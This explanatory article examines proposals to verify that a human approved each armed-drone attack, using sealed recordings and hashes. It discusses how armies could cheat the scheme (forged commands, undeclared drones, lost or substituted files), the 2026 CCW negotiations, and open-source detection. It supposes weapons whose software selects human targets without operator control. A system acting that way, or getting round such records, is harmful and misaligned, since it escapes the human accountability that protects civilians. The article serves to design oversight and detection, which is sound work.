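A file may already be false when the glass box seals it. Software on the drone could choose the truck while the console generated a fake command and a soldier tapped the controls for the camera. If the drone waited for the fake command before firing, all the recorded times would be in the right order. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, but the keys and cameras they propose would make forgery laborious and require more people to keep the secret.

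The record would be genuine even if the operator approved whatever the software suggested. Inspectors could measure how long the truck was on the screen before the operator approved the attack. But the scheme covers only attacks that took place, so it would not reveal how often operators rejected a suggestion. Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could hardly judge from a video of the operator's hands whether the commander had that information.

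A state could also use undeclared drones, which would have no glass box and so no record for inspectors to request. This is probably the easiest way to cheat, but it is risky in a war that leaves so much wreckage. The 2013 proposal requires every remotely operated weapon to be registered, so investigators who traced an unregistered drone to an army would have found a violation even if they could not work out how it chose its target.

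An army might say that artillery had destroyed a console and its files, and sometimes this would be true. Inspectors could compare the loss rate among the files they requested with the army's overall rate. If the army had lost 2 percent of its files overall but could not produce 10 of the 20 requested, artillery fire would be a poor explanation, unless the requested files covered attacks launched from unusually dangerous positions.

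Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically, and to test the equipment in simulations. Until they do, the scheme is better protected against someone who edits a file afterwards than against an army that plans the deception.

### Secrecy, software updates and definitions

Armies will object that the recordings could reveal their tactics and the quality of their cameras. Under the scheme, they would hand over only hashes during the fighting, and inspectors would see selected recordings about a year later. Gubrud and Altmann say that someone who stole the hash database would get only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be unreadable, but the times stored with them would show when an army attacked and how often. A year may also be too short a delay in a long war, since Russia's full-scale invasion was in its fifth year when the drone struck Zaporizhzhia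 in July 2026.

Gubrud and Altmann would also let a state reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash of the whole file makes that difficult, since inspectors need the entire file to check the hash. The glass box could instead hash the screen video, the commands and the identity codes separately. Short items would need random characters added before hashing, because otherwise someone could discover a six-digit operator code by hashing all one million possibilities.

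The scheme handles software updates well, because inspectors would check whether a person ordered each attack, whatever program the drone was running. But Gubrud and Altmann want to ban weapons capable of autonomous attacks as well as the attacks themselves. Because this check covers only attacks that have happened, even complete and accurate records would not reveal an autonomous mode that an army was saving for a bigger war.

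In 2021 UNIDIR raised the further difficulty that many weapons are hard to classify as either automatic or autonomous, and that even examining their insides will not always show what they can do. Rules that depend on a broad definition of autonomy could therefore be hard to enforce. Altmann avoids some of this difficulty by proposing a positive duty for an accountable human to control each attack. A treaty would still have to define control. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator must move a cursor onto the target, or whether saying "Go" is enough when the machine has found only one group of targets. They suggest requiring one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it. They would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people are too slow to react, but would never let a machine choose to attack a human.

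On 4 September 2026, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. This weakens the objection that states have no common definition.

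The legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the wording leaves important questions open (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The new text requires only that they operate together, so a distant sensor might count if it can contribute to an attack. In a network, the sensor that finds the target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, and inspectors would then struggle to decide where to put the glass boxes. The word "capable" is also a problem because it covers a drone whose crew has never switched on its autonomous mode.

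### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's review conference in Geneva did not agree to negotiate binding rules. According to Keaten's AP report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts will recommend whether that document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

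Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, and activists at the conference also blamed both countries.

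The drafts leading up to the conference contained no system of outside inspection. The closest provision in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, would require states to have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war, so each army would investigate itself. The draft would not require armies to record who approved an attack, and it would set up no organisation that could ask to see such a record.

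The July 2026 draft came closer because its paragraph 39(c) required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army could hardly trace how a weapon had operated without keeping some kind of log. But this requirement would not help outsiders check anything unless they also had a right to see the log.

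At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria said that a few delegations had then demanded major changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. When the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the final version at the same meeting, he listed human judgement and control, risk reduction and accountability, but neither inspections nor attack records. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

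Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how humans control these weapons. A state with this view is unlikely to accept glass boxes on its consoles.

An agreement without inspections could still have some effect. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body, although neither ban has compliance measures. But those bans are easier to police informally because doctors can examine the wounds, whereas a victim's injuries do not show whether a person or software chose the target.

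### What open-source investigators could contribute

Outsiders already play a large part in enforcing the landmine ban. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a project run by non-governmental organisations, as the ban's de facto verification system, and they want a similar body for autonomous weapons. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of violations, such as reactions that seem too fast for a human or more separate groups of drones than an army could plausibly have operators for.

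Such leads could be much more productive than random checks. Suppose that an army carries out 500,000 attacks in a month and that software chose the target in 50 of them. Inspectors who opened 300 records at random would have only a 3 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. Now suppose that open-source investigators pick out 20 suspicious attacks, and that each has a one in ten chance of being autonomous. The chance of finding at least one is then

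$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The figures are invented, and the second calculation assumes that the investigators are good at spotting suspicious attacks. The investigators would also mostly see attacks near towns, where people have phones, so inspectors would still need random checks to cover the rest of the front.

The treaty organisation would need a threshold for opening an inquiry, or an enemy could flood it with forged videos. Gubrud and Altmann say only that there should be "sufficient evidence" of illegal autonomous operation. A workable rule might require a geolocated video and a second, independent item, such as wreckage with a serial number. The organisation could ask for the weapon's record without first proving that software chose the target, since the record should settle that question.

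Open-source evidence could also reveal that an army had given inspectors the record of a different attack. If an army carries out 500,000 attacks a month, it seals about 700 records an hour, so using shadows to date a video to within an hour would leave about 700 candidates. An army with something to hide could offer a genuine recording of another attack that was properly approved. Investigators could check whether the recording and the public video show the same truck on the same stretch of road, with its shadow pointing the same way. The organisation should also refuse to accept one record as the explanation for two attacks.

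This would have given inspectors an easier question to answer about the strike on Zaporizhzhia. If Russia had joined such a treaty, they could have asked it for the record of a human selecting a target near that gas station on the morning of 6 July. If Russia could produce neither the record nor a credible account of how its army lost it, Russia would have been in breach regardless of how the weapon's code worked.

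States could try part of this without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. Ukraine, for example, could deposit hashes of its operators' recordings every day without showing anyone the videos. If someone later accused it of an autonomous attack, it could release the recording, and the hash would show that the file existed before the accusation. Ukraine could still leave out attacks it wanted to hide, and the intermediary would learn of them only if someone else had evidence of them.
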